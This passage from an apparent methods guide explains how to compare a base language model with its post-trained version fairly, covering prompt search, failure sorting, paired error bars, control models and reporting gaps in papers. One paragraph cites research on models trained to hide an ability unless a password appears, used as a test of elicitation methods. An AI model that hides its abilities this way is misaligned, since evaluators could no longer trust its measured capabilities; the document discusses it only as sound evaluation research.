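The 32-point gap is the right figure for a claim about usefulness if people would otherwise type bare questions into the base model. If they already have a good prompt for it, the tuned model's advantage as shipped is 7 points (62% against 55%). None of the four scores can support a claim about reliability, because each averages single attempts at different problems. A claim about new ability would have to start from the 9-point gap, but it would need more evidence, since a model can gain 9 points by solving more often the problems it already solved sometimes.

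Elicitation could plausibly produce a 25-point gap. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### Before the main test

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol as a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They also guard against test data leaking into their development material, look for and fix egregious failures, and report both failed and successful attempts. Reporting failed attempts is especially useful in a comparison with a base model, because it shows how hard the researchers tried to make that model succeed.

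It also helps to write the plan down before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them. For this comparison, the tester would record that the main result will be the gap between the two best scores, because someone who decides afterwards can pick the most flattering pair out of four.

The tester has to find the exact model that post-training started from. A model trained with RLVR may have started from an instruction-tuned or distilled model, as some in Yue and colleagues' experiments did. Comparing it with the original base model would credit RLVR with everything the earlier stages added. If the developer doesn't disclose the starting point, the tester can still compare the two released models, but can't attribute the difference to a particular stage of training.

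Testers should improve prompts and tools on a development set and then score the model on a separate test set, as METR (2024) recommends in its guidelines for capability elicitation. Suppose instead that a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 55%, on the same 100 problems. The best prompt will score about 64% on average by luck alone if the prompts' errors are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same problems. A tester who reported that score would wrongly conclude that the base model had matched the tuned one.

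METR also suggests sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- *Spurious* failures include refusals, badly formatted answers and bugs in the test software. A small fix removes them on almost any task.
- *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

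Evaluators try to reduce all failures, spurious or real, on the development set. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, they repair it or count the attempt as a success, but they don't correct real failures. A base model that gives the right answer and then invents another question has failed spuriously, while one that adds up the numbers wrongly has probably failed for real.

METR designed this procedure to estimate the most that one model could do. It described the procedure as informed guesswork and said it hadn't yet been tested in a full evaluation. Testers who use the procedure to compare two models can create a gap between them by repairing one model's failures more generously than the other's. Whoever sorts the failures should follow written rules and, where possible, not know which model produced each output.

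### Equal effort may not be equal help

In the invented example, the tester tries 20 prompts on each model. Both models get the same amount of the tester's time, but the tuned model's developer has already put far more work into making it respond well to plain requests. The tester may also be better at writing instructions for an assistant than at writing the opening of a document that a base model would continue with a correct solution. Another 20 prompts might raise the base model from 55% to 59% and leave the tuned model at 64%, which would cut the gap from 9 points to 5.

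It is therefore better to keep working on each model until its development score stops rising, and to report how the score changed with effort. METR's guidelines include a stopping rule that takes less work: address the five most important causes of failure, then stop if the remaining failures are of new types. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests having another team try. For a comparison like this one, the second team would ideally be people who want the base model to win.

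Both models should also have the same limits on tokens and samples, set high enough that raising them barely changes the scores. If that would cost too much, the tester can report scores at two or three budgets. Worked examples use tokens too, so the tester has to state whether the limit covers the prompt.

### Scoring the stored outputs

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring both models' outputs by the same criteria. The network is a group of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States. Prompts and settings should be standardised only as far as the evaluation's purpose requires, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly. The guide also advises evaluators to log every change to the method,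 with its effect on the results, and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Testers should keep every output so that they can score it again with a second extractor and see how much of the gap comes from format. This is worth doing even when a first check suggests that training taught mostly format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mainly changed the layout of the answers. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy under a lenient scorer rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then 98.3% of the replies used the required tags, and the strict scorer also gave 40.8%. By using both scorers, the researchers found a modest gain in reasoning alongside a much larger change in format.

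### How large is the margin on nine points?

The 500 problems are a sample of all the problems the tester could have used, so the 9-point gap would change somewhat with a different set. For a model with success rate p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 2.2 points for the base model at 55% and 2.1 for the tuned model at 64%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

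SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 3.1 points

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

The errors usually aren't independent, because both models answered the same problems and tend to find the same ones hard. A test set with too many easy problems raises both scores and has less effect on the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the difference on each problem and working out the standard error from those differences. This is equivalent to

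SE(gap, paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. With r at 0.5, the margin in the example falls from 6.1 points to 4.3, and the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 13 points.

A correlation of 0.5 would correspond to results like these:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 236 | 39 |
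| Base model wrong | 84 | 141 |

The models differ on 123 of the 500 problems, and the tuned model leads 84 to 39 on those. This lead of 45 problems, or 9% of the 500, is the whole gap. Pairing helps less when the two models' scores are less correlated across problems, and it would widen the margin if r were negative, but Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models.

By the same calculation, a test of 500 problems with one answer each has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points at this correlation. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability would take about 2,100 problems.

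Repeating the test with different seeds also helps testers detect smaller gaps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable gap falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Further repeats would help little, because most of the remaining noise comes from the limited set of questions. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour the test measures.

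The tester also can't count ten answers to one problem as ten results, and has to average them into one. A similar issue arises when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this on real data, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which suggests that such mistakes are common.

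Four scores allow six pairwise comparisons. If a tester checks all six at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%. Naming the main comparison in advance avoids most of this risk. For studies that need to rank several models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 questions. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does paired and grouped calculations directly from the output of common testing programs.

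A claim about reliability needs an estimate of how often each model succeeds, with a margin of error. Pass@k is a poor choice for this, partly because its rankings are unstable when there are few samples. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend estimating the underlying success rate and the range of values compatible with the data. With no prior information, their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so its main advantage is that it also reports uncertainty.

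### Control models and what a failure can prove

A tester can check the procedure by running it on two sets of answers from the same model. If it shows a 5-point gap between two sets from the base model, the tester should not trust a 9-point gap between different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a test of this kind. It also tests for equivalence, which matters when a study reports that post-training changed nothing. With a margin of error of 4.3 points, a measured gap of 1 point would be compatible with a true gap of 5. Before claiming that two models are equally good, a tester should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval around the measured gap falls within that limit.

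A different control tests whether the elicitation works. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A tester can try to bring out the ability without the password, using the same methods and effort as in the main comparison. If those methods fail on a model that certainly has the ability, their failure on the base model is only weak evidence that the base model lacks it. Success is encouraging, but an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that a base model simply doesn't show.

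The comparison should also include a base model from another family, given the same post-training. For example, rewards unrelated to correctness improved Qwen's performance in mathematics far more than Llama's, so a study of Qwen alone would have suggested that such rewards help models in general.

To check a claim of new ability, the tester can take the 84 problems that only the tuned model solved and sample the base model many more times on each, with its best prompt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a test like this on 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. If the base model in the invented example solved 80 of the 84 problems this way, only four would remain as candidates for a new ability, and the tester would still have to check that the 80 solutions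 weren't lucky guesses.

If a base model fails a problem in all 64 attempts, its success rate is probably below about 5% with the prompt and settings used. Those failures don't show how it would do with other prompts. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly brought out abilities that a model's first testers missed, sometimes long after its release. A report should therefore say that the tested methods didn't bring out the ability within the budget, and describe those methods well enough for someone else to try others.

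### What papers leave out

Published studies seldom give that much detail. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Out of 112,303 records, they identified 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, programming, education, science or other applied fields. They could get readable full texts for 4,766 of these and checked what those texts disclosed about the tests.

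| What the full text stated | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on or off | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

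Missing details make it hard to tell which model a result describes. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best available model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate most test dates, and among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

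A language model did most of the reading for this audit, and two people labelled 231 papers to check some of its judgements. The full texts covered about a quarter of the papers, with a disproportionate number from medicine, so the exact percentages may not hold for the rest. The audit also records only whether a paper described its prompts. A paper that tried one bad prompt could pass that check by describing it, so the 71.9% does not measure how good the elicitation was.

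Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. At minimum, a paper would state the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure, and whether reasoning mode was on, which would take about two sentences. They have not yet reconciled this with a separate specification of the checklist, in which the minimum is the model version and test date.

The 13 item titles don't mention answer extractors or how much prompt searching each model received, but a comparison of base and tuned models should report both. A few lines would be enough for the invented example. They would give the two model versions, the test date and all four scores. They would also state that the tester chose from 20 prompts per model on 100 separate problems, took one answer per problem under the same token limit, and scored the outputs with two extractors. The main result would read "9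 points, 95% interval 5 to 13, paired by problem".

### Which controls to keep when money is short

Full elicitation is expensive. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could carry out the procedure in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* within a month, and warns that finding and correcting failures by hand may take a lot of labour. Testing agents costs much more than collecting short answers, but even the invented comparison soon requires thousands of answers. One answer per problem in each of the four settings takes 2,000 answers. Trying 20 prompts per model on 100 development problems takes 4,000. Nine more answers per problem in the two best settings would add 9,000, and sampling the base model 64 times on the 84 disputed problems would add over 5,000. Post-training another base model as a control would probably cost more than all of these combined.

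If not every control is feasible, the search for a good base-model prompt should take priority. It alone reduced the tuned model's lead from 32 points to 7, while the search for a better tuned-model prompt raised the lead by only 2. Even a small search is much better than none. Checking the model version, scoring stored outputs with another extractor, and calculating a paired margin take almost no extra work. Reading about 50 replies from each model takes an afternoon and may reveal a fault that both extractors missed.

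The tester can skip extra seeds if the test has 500 problems, but not if it has 30. When more problems are available, adding a new one reduces the uncertainty more than sampling another answer to an old one. The tester can also postpone the control model, the practice for both models and the extensive sampling. Without them, the tester can report that the tuned model was right more often than the best prompted base model they found, but not that post-training gave it a new ability.
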